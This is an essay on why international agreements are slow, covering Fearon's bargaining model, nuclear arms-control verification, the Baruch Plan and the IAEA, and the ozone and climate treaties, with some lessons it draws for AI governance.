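Even governments that would all gain from an agreement may put it off. A standard view in international relations research was that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats can expect retaliation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but adds that states must agree on a deal before they can enforce it. If the deal will last a long time, better terms are worth more, so each side has more reason to hold out for them.

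In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. They wait until one gives in. They then live under the chosen deal, and either can cheat until the other notices. A state keeps to the deal if

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)]

where *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future, Δ the time needed to detect and answer cheating, *a* the yearly gain from cheating, *z* the yearly benefit of keeping the deal, and *c* the yearly cost of having no cooperation. Suppose *r* is 5%, *a* is 1,000 and *c* is zero. A state that gets 40 a year from the deal will keep to it only if the other side can catch cheating within about ten months. A state that gets 60 a year will keep to it if detection takes up to about 15 months. If neither deal would hold, the states have no reason to bargain seriously. If only one would hold,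 they have nothing to fight over.

When both would hold, the bargaining becomes a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting is costly and the first to quit loses the prize. Say that each side gets *H* a year from its favourite deal and *L* a year from the other's. Winning brings an extra *H* − *L* every year, which is worth (*H* − *L*)/*r* today. Waiting costs *L* a year, because that is what the state could have had by giving in. Each side is willing to go on waiting only if the chance that its opponent gives in makes up for this cost. Writing *h* for the yearly rate at which the opponent concedes, the two balance when

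*h*(*H* − *L*)/*r* = *L*, so *h* = *rL*/(*H* − *L*).

Since either side may concede, the expected wait is 1/(2*h*), or (*H* − *L*)/(2*rL*).

With *H* = 60, *L* = 40 and *r* = 5%, each side has about a 10% chance of conceding in any year, and the expected wait is five years. With a 70–30 split, the expected wait is about 13 years, and nearly half of such disputes would still be open after ten years.

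| *H* | *L* | *r* | Yearly cost of no deal to each side | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 5% | 0 | 5 years |
| 60 | 40 | 10% | 0 | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 40 | 5% | 20 | 3.3 years |
| 70 | 30 | 5% | 0 | 13.3 years |

This version is a special case of Fearon's model, in which the deals need not be symmetric and each state also suffers a loss while there is no agreement. If both suffer the same loss *c*, the wait becomes (*H* − *L*)/(2*r*(*L* + *c*)), which is why the wait in the third row is shorter than in the first. Fearon gives an example with heavy losses from disagreement in which the states settle within a year about 63% of the time. The model also allows for one side giving in immediately, so the waits in the table apply only to disputes in which neither side does.

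In a second version, each state keeps secret how much it loses from disagreement, so it can hold out to show that it is tough. Fearon puts the average wait at (ln 8 − 1)/*r*, or roughly 1/*r*, but that is the average time at which the more stubborn side would have quit. A deal comes when the first side quits, so the average wait is (1 − ln 2)/*r*, or about six years at a 5% discount rate instead of 22. Patience still lengthens the wait, so the main result holds.

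The model's biggest simplification is that the states cannot compromise between their positions. Standard bargaining models predict an immediate deal when states can make any offer and know each other's position, but long delays can return when states have private information. The model also leaves out parliaments, scientific disagreement and drafting. Adding more states can lengthen or shorten the delay. It can shorten it because the others may go ahead without a state that holds out. France and Germany used that threat against Britain while negotiating the Single European Act, a 1986 revision of the European Community's treaties.

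Fearon's evidence is suggestive at best. Governments often agree quickly on short joint tasks, such as propping up a currency, while Russia and Japan have argued for decades over the Kuril Islands. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up the arms race indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. But a historian of the arms talks concludes that most American officials preferred an arms race to any deal they could get, in which case there was nothing to bargain over. Fearon did not run a statistical test, because governments' patience is hard to measure.

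If Fearon is right, states should find permanent institutions the hardest to agree on and should reach temporary deals sooner. That could help with a fast technology whose rules everyone expects to rewrite in a few years. It would not help much if a few years' advantage could decide which state dominates afterwards, because even a temporary deal could then have permanent consequences.

### Learning to check

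In Fearon's model, states bargain seriously only if they can detect cheating soon enough, and detecting it often requires equipment and procedures that do not yet exist. In the 1950s Soviet leaders refused on-site inspections because they expected the inspectors to spy, and American governments called arms limits without inspections dangerous. The two sides made progress where each could watch the other from outside. Their 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, under water and in space but left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. Spy satellites later let each side count the other's missiles, and the first treaty to limit them followed in 1972.

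The first fully contained underground nuclear test took place in Nevada in September 1957 (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*). By early 1958 a US committee was studying whether a network of stations could monitor a test ban, and international experts began meeting in Geneva that year. By the late 1960s seismologists could detect underground tests as well as negotiators had wanted in 1963. But governments did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, so missing technology explains perhaps the first ten years of the delay and little of the rest.

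CTBTO (2026), a factsheet from the organisation preparing to run the treaty, reports that over 90% of the monitoring network's 337 planned facilities are working and that they detected every nuclear test North Korea has declared. The network is operating before the treaty has taken legal effect, which reverses the usual order.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, but a factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, was still assembling the permitted SS-25. FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and rail cars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. Negotiators therefore gave American inspectors the right to scan rail cars as they left the plant,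 and to look inside an opened canister eight times a year.

The inspectors arrived in July 1988, a month after the treaty entered into force, but had no working X-ray scanner for well over a year. According to FAS, the two governments didn't sign detailed procedures until December 1989, and technicians installed the X-ray source the next month. Soviet officials then objected to the safety rules and to the storage of data on magnetic tape. In March 1990 they sent missiles out of the plant unscanned, and the US secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart. FAS reports that experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on a compromise. The scanner was running by the end of the month, 27 months after the treaty was signed.

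The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Washington feared conservative critics would use this technical dispute against new arms treaties. The INF Treaty still worked during the delay because inspectors could measure rail cars and open canisters. But monitoring could not guarantee that the treaty would last. Inspectors had the right to watch the factory gates for at most 13 years. The United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

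### Do interests or designs decide?

If bargaining and domestic politics cause most of the delay, better treaty designs may not help much. Anton Leicht argues this about AI in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. Leicht thinks many proposals assume that the right treaty design just hasn't been found yet, when the main powers have little interest in any agreement the others could accept. The problem gets worse over time because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is and how much it matters, and each change can undo compromises that officials made under the old view.

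Leicht's example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. The victors of the First World War kept up an expensive naval race for years after the war, although the case for stopping was obvious. They stopped when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

The timing fits Leicht's argument, but the treaty's design also mattered. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in November 1921 with a plan that named the ships each navy should scrap, and the powers signed a treaty less than three months later. Battleships are also hard to hide, so the treaty needed no inspectors. But the design left the number of cruisers unlimited, and navies soon competed to build them. Japan's decision in 1934 to leave the treaty also supports Leicht's argument, since it followed a change in Japan's aims,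 not in the text.

One treaty cannot prove a general rule, and "interests aligned" explains little if the only evidence for it is that governments signed. In the naval case, Britain's finances provide separate evidence. The test ban also supports Leicht, because its monitoring network has been built but some ratifications are still missing. So does the Baruch Plan of 1946, a detailed American proposal for controlling atomic energy that governments never adopted.

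Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, makes the opposite case in Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. He credits the X-ray scanner with making the INF Treaty possible and wants similar tools for AI, but the treaty was signed and in force long before the scanner worked. A weaker version of his claim holds up better, because the agreed right to scan and open canisters reassured the United States that the Soviet Union could go on building SS-25s without hiding SS-20s among them. Good verification can change what a government will accept, so interests and designs are not fully separate.

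The two camps give similar practical advice. Leicht wants narrow, modular proposals ready for leaders to use at a crisis summit. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, who appears alongside Fist, wants verification tools ready before governments agree on what to verify. Either approach would get design done during the years of deadlock, so that it doesn't hold up an agreement later. But some of the work can't be done early. American engineers could have built an X-ray scanner before 1987, but they could not have settled with Soviet officials how to run it at Votkinsk until Moscow had decided to let them in.

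## Nuclear energy, from fission to working safeguards

Nuclear energy is a good test of whether an early design speeds up agreement. American experts had a detailed plan for international control within eight months of the bombing of Hiroshima, but governments never adopted it. The agency that now inspects nuclear sites grew out of a later, much more modest proposal. Its inspectors could not begin checking all the nuclear material in a country until 1972.

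### Warnings in secret

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. Physicists soon saw that a fast enough chain reaction would explode, but they did not know how much uranium a bomb would need. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough. In a memorandum to the British government, they described the blast and the deadly radiation and saw little hope of protecting people from either.

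Frisch and Peierls warned of a weapon, but an international institution was needed because of the danger of an arms race. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill of this danger in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. Bohr wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control, but neither did. In September, two senior American science officials advised that other countries could catch up within four years. In June 1945, seven scientists on the project in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited ground first. They feared that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for any agreement.

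Governments kept all these papers secret, which complicates the dating. A warning is normally dated from its publication, and the public learned of the bomb only after Hiroshima. But British officials had a warning they could act on in March 1940, so the table below uses that date. Secrecy hindered debate more than it hindered rivals, since Soviet spies were reporting on the project while American legislators and voters knew almost nothing about it.

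### Seven weeks of design

Once the bomb was public, the first political decisions came quickly. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, records the sequence. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for a UN commission on atomic energy, and in December the Soviet Union agreed. On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up the commission without a dissenting vote and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and to protect states that complied from those that cheated. The resolution barely counts as a binding decision, because it committed the Assembly to a commission with a defined task but did not oblige any state to give anything up.

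In Washington, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, was already preparing the American position. On 23 January it passed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency in Tennessee. They included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants toured the plants, saw whatever secrets they asked for and finished on 16 March, 52 days after they began. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

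The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 rejected reliance on inspections, although its five consultants had started by trying to design an inspection system. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material are much the same work until a late stage, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. By one estimate, a single plant for separating uranium-235 would need 300 inspectors. Few good scientists would want such a policing job, and those who took it would fall behind the people they were checking and be unable to search intelligently for a plant that worked on a principle they didn't know. As long as governments ran dangerous plants themselves, each would suspect the others and have a reason to cheat first.

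The consultants therefore proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that produced plutonium, the other bomb material. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know at least as much as anyone trying to evade it. Countries and companies could get licences for safer work, such as running small research reactors with fuel leased from the Authority.

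This would make inspection much easier. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. If the Authority suspected a hidden site that it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court and ask for access. The consultants also wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles across several countries in case the system broke down. If one government seized those on its soil, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs.

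Working this fast had drawbacks. The licensed uses depended on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be useless for bombs. After the plan became public on 28 March, so many questions followed that the general who had run the bomb project called a conference of scientists on denaturing, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press notice from 9 April. Zaidi and Dafoe write that this kind of denaturing is not technically possible, although experts then believed it was.

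The consultants also left others to write the charter, including its voting rules and finances, and to decide when the United States would stop making bombs. They thought the timetable could determine whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked, so they treated it as a matter for diplomats.

### Who goes first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. In Putnam's terms, Truman was attending to the domestic side of the negotiation. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He then presented a version of the plan that departed from the consultants' design. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules, and punishment would be certain and fast and could include atomic attack.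 Private companies would have a larger role in mining and refining. The process would begin with a survey of uranium deposits, including those in the Soviet Union.

The survey was a serious problem for Moscow. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Under the plan, it would lose both at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until near the end and could withdraw before then.

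Baruch cared more about the veto. Wallace and Acheson thought this was a mistake, because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it whatever the Security Council did. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, which left little room to compromise.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. This reversed the order of steps in the American plan, since the United States would have had to give up its bombs before it had any good way to check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

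The commission approved a report based on the American plan at the end of December 1946, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No plan could work without Soviet participation, so the abstentions amounted to a veto. The Security Council returned the problem to the commission in March 1947. The commission issued a second report that September, and in its third, in May 1948, it admitted that the talks had reached a stalemate. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

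### Was control ever possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure had several causes and that removing one would not have prevented it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where to find Soviet plants. The American army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and officials counted on the bomb to make up for them. Many officials also expected the monopoly to last for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

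Wu puts more of the blame on how the Americans negotiated, arguing that they relied too heavily on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed from a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe also cite a historian who thinks Baruch intended the plan as propaganda, and another, Vladislav Zubok, who speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

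Historians more sympathetic to Bohr, such as Martin Sherwin, think an agreement might have been possible in 1944, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies and neither had a bomb. This is hard to test. Soviet spies were already reporting on the bomb project, so telling Stalin about it would have revealed less than Churchill feared, but might also have earned little gratitude.

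The evidence against a deal in 1946 is stronger. Neither government would probably have preferred the other's plan to no deal at all, so in Fearon's terms they had nothing to bargain over. A better charter would not have changed that, but a different timetable might have helped a little, since the two plans clashed most directly over the order of steps.

### A smaller job for a new agency

The next serious proposal was much less demanding. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower suggested an agency that would collect nuclear material from the advanced nuclear countries and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Under the plan, which became known as Atoms for Peace, no country had to surrender its bombs, mines or factories. Eisenhower hoped it would reduce the stock of material available for weapons and give other countries a reason not to want them.

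After secret talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, a small group of states drafted a statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Trevor Findlay's chapter in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024). A larger conference approved the statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957, about three and a half years after the speech. Findlay thinks it helped that one country drove the process, since an open negotiation among all states would probably have produced a less coherent result.

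According to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the United States also meant Atoms for Peace to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks and to turn public attention away from its military side.

The agency never became the fuel bank that Eisenhower had described. More countries started their own programmes, and the United States and then the Soviet Union preferred to supply their partners directly. The agency turned instead to what its officials call safeguards, checks that nobody has diverted peaceful nuclear material to weapons. Governments owned the plants and outsiders inspected them, which was close to the system that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected in 1946. As Röhrlich observes of the nuclear rules in general, states adopted the instruments they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

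### What the inspectors could see

At first, safeguards were voluntary and narrow. A country that received a reactor or fuel could agree to let the agency check how it used them, but inspectors could look only at what the agreement covered. They had no right to visit a second reactor that the country built on its own. The agency adopted its first safeguards rules, for small reactors, in 1961 and began inspecting those reactors around 1962.

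The Non-Proliferation Treaty changed this. The General Assembly had called for such a treaty in 1961, states signed it in 1968, and it entered into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. The five that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept theirs and promised to negotiate disarmament. The agency's board agreed on a model for comprehensive safeguards agreements in 1971, and the first such agreement, with Finland, took effect in February 1972.

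Under a comprehensive agreement, a country declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors audit the declaration. They count and weigh items, analyse samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. The whole agency has about 200 inspectors, fewer than the 300 that the consultants expected a single plant to need. The five nuclear powers accept safeguards only voluntarily.

The audit was good at catching a country that diverted declared material but poor at finding material and plants that a country had never declared. Inspectors could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but in practice they inspected only what had been declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme for years. Part of the work took place at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where inspectors regularly checked declared fuel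 in other buildings. The consultants had warned in 1946 that it is far easier to spot an operation that should not exist than to tell whether a lawful one hides an unlawful purpose.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it reports much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. It also lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take dust and soil samples, which can reveal unreported work. The protocol is voluntary. Most states have accepted it, but Findlay lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia among those that had not by 2024. Separate conventions, some written after Chernobyl, cover reactor accidents but do not provide for compulsory inspections.

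Even then, finding hidden work often depended on outsiders. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. Agency inspectors investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, so its board reported the case to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

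### The stages in years

| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the risk | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | Frisch–Peierls memorandum, March 1940 | 1 year 3 months |
| Making policy | March 1940 | UN resolution on control, January 1946 | 5 years 10 months |
| Designing institutions | January 1946 | Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | 7 weeks |
| Creating institutions, to legal founding | March 1946 | IAEA statute in force, July 1957 | 11 years 4 months |
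| Creating institutions, to first inspections | March 1946 | About 1962 | About 16 years |
| Creating institutions, to comprehensive safeguards | March 1946 | First agreement in force, February 1972 | Nearly 26 years |

The first inspections came about 23 years after the discovery of fission, and comprehensive safeguards came about 33 years after it. Most of the policy stage fell in wartime, when the countries that would have had to negotiate were fighting and some were racing to build the bomb. Counted from Hiroshima, the policy stage lasted less than six months.

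Design was quick compared with agreement, but seven weeks understates how long design took. The report written in those weeks left out too much to be a full blueprint, and the first complete one was the IAEA statute of 1956. By that measure design took more than ten years, though for much of that time governments were deadlocked or not negotiating at all.

Misjudging how much time there was contributed more to the delay than ignorance of the danger, which every government that voted in January 1946 had publicly acknowledged. Lilienthal's consultants wrote that the American position would change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested its bomb less than three and a half years later. Officials who expected a long monopoly saw little harm in waiting.

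The stages also ran out of order. Governments founded the agency in 1957, but the treaty that gave it its main task dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. This order probably saved time, because the agency already had inspectors and years of practice with narrower agreements when the treaty took effect. Comprehensive safeguards could therefore start within two years.

Oddly, it also lets India, Pakistan and Israel, which belong to the agency but never joined the treaty, sit on the board that judges whether other countries have broken it. Findlay would avoid this by having a treaty create its own agency, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does. But that treaty still lacks the last ratifications it needs to take effect, so this tidier method can be much slower.

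Whether the institutions came too late depends on the danger. They were far too late to prevent an arms race. By 1959 the two superpowers had more than 10,000 warheads, and the agency had not yet carried out an inspection.

They did better at limiting the number of nuclear states. In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. According to Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, only ten countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons, and one, South Africa, gave them up. It is hard to say how much safeguards contributed, because bombs are also difficult and expensive to build, and some countries relied on an ally's weapons. Vermeer adds that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of weapons, even though it produced many of the tools later used to limit that spread.

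### Warnings about the comparison with AI

People who want an international body for AI often cite the IAEA as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear case and collects the main objections to the comparison. AI has uses across the economy, while a nuclear weapon has only one. Software is easier to copy and harder to detect than uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Private companies lead AI development, and it moves faster than nuclear technology did. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has settled the question.

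Röhrlich thinks some of these contrasts oversimplify nuclear history. Most nuclear crises have been arguments about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lies, although critics say that line is clear for nuclear technology and not for AI. She also rejects the story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders they had to stop the spread of the bomb, because several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not stop it.

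Hatz defends the comparison on narrower grounds, arguing that even a case that isn't a template can show what is likely to fail and make bold proposals easier to discuss. In *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei similarly takes the Baruch Plan as a sign that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly.

Vermeer would use a nuclear-style system only for AI that could do broad harm, takes large resources to build, and depends on physical equipment that someone can monitor. The advanced chips used to train frontier models may meet the last condition. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them. Also, a thief who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, does not need the chips used to train it.

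The nuclear record is only one case of how long governance takes, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution that one large shock could have changed the outcome. Its slow steps were due to the Cold War as well as the technology. But governments in 1946 had an advantage they lack with AI. The United States owned every bomb and every plant that made them, so it could have offered to hand them over without first bringing private developers under control.

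## Ozone and climate compared

Binding international limits on the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, which private companies made, took effect 15 years after the first scientific warning. Binding limits on the gases that warm the climate took almost twice as long. Governments used the same method both times, a framework convention followed by a protocol with limits, so something other than the method must explain most of the difference in speed.

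### From spray cans to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use around 1930 as a coolant for refrigerators, replacing gases that were poisonous or flammable. Manufacturers later put them in air conditioners and above all in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in a paper that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone in a chain reaction that leaves the chlorine free to destroy more. Ozone shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and losing 1% of it would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year, according to a 1971 estimate.

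At that point the danger was theoretical, and nobody had measured any ozone loss. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that an executive at DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, told a US Senate panel that the idea was purely speculative. American shoppers still cut their demand for spray cans by more than half. In 1977 Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act on a reasonable expectation of harm, without waiting for proof. In 1978 the agency used another law to ban CFCs in nonessential sprays, and American production of aerosols fell by nearly 95%.

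European governments declined to follow. Britain earned a good deal of foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the biggest producers. American support weakened too. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known what they had since learned. But a year later the United States proposed a worldwide aerosol ban, which would have cost it almost nothing because it already had one. The talks were still deadlocked at the end of 1984.

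In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which called for research and general measures to protect the ozone layer but limited no chemical. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% between 1957 and 1984. This "ozone hole" alarmed the public in a way that the theory had not.

When serious bargaining over limits began in December 1986, the United States wanted a 95% cut in CFCs and the European Community wanted a freeze. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 settled on a 50% cut by 1998. Developing countries, which had used few CFCs, could increase their use up to a set level for ten years before making cuts. The protocol entered into force in January 1989, and an initial freeze took effect that July. In 1990 governments created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change and replaced the 50% target with a full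 phase-out by 2000 in developed countries. They brought the date forward in 1992, as *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* records.

By 2025 countries had phased out more than 99% of the substances under control, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025). The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because some CFCs last a century or more. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world but not until 2066 over Antarctica.

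The size of the hole in any single year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026), a bulletin from the World Meteorological Organization, reports that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades. The 2026 hole, however, was the largest in ten years. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes government scientists who blame unusual polar winds and estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak level.

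### Climate's longer road

Scientists had suspected a climate problem for much longer. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet, though he expected most people to benefit. The first credible warning was probably the Charney report of 1979, by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. It estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Some scientists had given warnings earlier, so counting from 1979 gives a low estimate of governments' delay.

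In 1988 two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists review published research, but the panel does none of its own. Governments approve the summary line by line. This process gives them a shared account of the evidence. Chesterman lists the panel among the popular models for a global body on AI.

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. It called for reports on emissions and aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but it had no numerical limits, mainly because the United States resisted them. The US Senate approved it unanimously. In 1995 the convention's members agreed in Berlin to negotiate limits for industrialised countries only. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that would exempt developing countries from limits or seriously harm the American economy.

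The Kyoto Protocol, adopted five months later, exempted developing countries. It required industrialised countries as a group to bring their emissions about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol could take effect only once countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. Without the United States, that depended on Russia, and the protocol did not take effect until February 2005. The European Union as a whole met its target, although Sunstein thought in 2007 that most of its members would miss theirs. Global emissions kept rising.

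The Paris Agreement of December 2015 let each country choose its own pledge. It entered into force within a year, much faster than Kyoto, but governments had given up negotiating each other's limits. Under current policies, the world would still warm by 2.6°C by 2100, according to The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026). The United States left the agreement in January 2026. In November, the annual climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, ended without agreement on a proposed pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

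### Where the time went

The table uses the same dating rules for both problems and includes only international decisions. If national decisions were included, ozone policy would have taken four years, from the 1974 paper to the American aerosol ban.

| Stage | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the risk | CFCs introduced, about 1930, to Molina and Rowland, 1974: 44 years | Coal-powered industry, 1700s, to Charney report, 1979: two centuries or more |
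| Making policy | 1974 to Vienna Convention, March 1985: 11 years | 1979 to framework convention, May 1992: 13 years |
| Designing institutions | March 1985 to Montreal Protocol, September 1987: 2 years 6 months | May 1992 to Kyoto Protocol, December 1997: 5 years 7 months |
| Creating institutions, to legal founding | September 1987 to January 1989: 1 year 3 months | December 1997 to February 2005: 7 years 2 months |
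| Creating institutions, to first limits | September 1987 to July 1989: 1 year 10 months | December 1997 to January 2008: 10 years |
| From warning to first limits | 15 years | About 28 years |

Some of these marks are debatable. The two conventions barely count as policy decisions, since they bound governments only to general aims. Kyoto was an incomplete blueprint, because governments did not finish its detailed rules until 2001. Ending the design stage for climate in 2001 would lengthen that stage and shorten the creation stage, but would not change the total.

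Governments took about as long to agree on a framework convention for ozone as for climate. Limits on CFCs applied within about four years of their convention, while limits on greenhouse gases took nearly sixteen. So most of the difference arose after governments had formally acknowledged both problems.

### Agreeing on a forum first

A framework convention usually sets out aims and broad duties and creates a regular meeting of the parties and a secretariat, according to Villalobos and Maas in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. Governments that disagree about limits can still agree to all of this, then hire staff, collect data and get used to negotiating with each other while they continue to argue about limits. Joining also assures a government of a place in later negotiations, which gives doubters a reason to sign.

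In the four-stage argument, this means creation can begin before policy is finished. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on ozone a year before its framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, entered into force in September 1988.

The framework can also reduce the number of veto players later. According to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), Presidents Obama and Biden relied on the 1992 convention to join and rejoin the Paris Agreement without a new Senate vote. But later agreements then depend on the framework. The United States is due to leave the convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the agreement.

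The Montreal Protocol also has a way of tightening its limits without a new treaty. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the protocol's article on control measures, sets out how an "adjustment" works:

1. Expert panels report on the science, the technology and the costs.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that it has a majority among developing countries and a majority among the rest.
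4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the UN formally notifies them.

Until a 1990 amendment, the two-thirds majority needed for a change also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's text of the amendment. This let the largest users block changes. The present rule gives developing countries as a group a similar power.

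The 1990 adjustments took just over eight months from decision to legal force, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The 1992 adjustments took ten months and the 1995 adjustments took eight. No parliament had to ratify them, because governments had accepted the procedure when they joined the protocol.

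An adjustment can change only the amount and timing of cuts in chemicals already on the list. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed on an amendment to control hydrofluorocarbons. It entered into force in January 2019, more than two years later.

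The main drawback of the framework method is that governments can stop at the framework. Villalobos and Maas cite the argument that needing a framework is already a sign of deadlock, so the protocols that follow are likely to be slow. Kyoto took effect 11 years after the climate convention did, and Paris 22 years after. The two protocols to the UN's biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. Montreal took effect just over three months after its convention, but it looks like an exception. A framework's vague duties also let reluctant governments do the minimum and claim to have complied.

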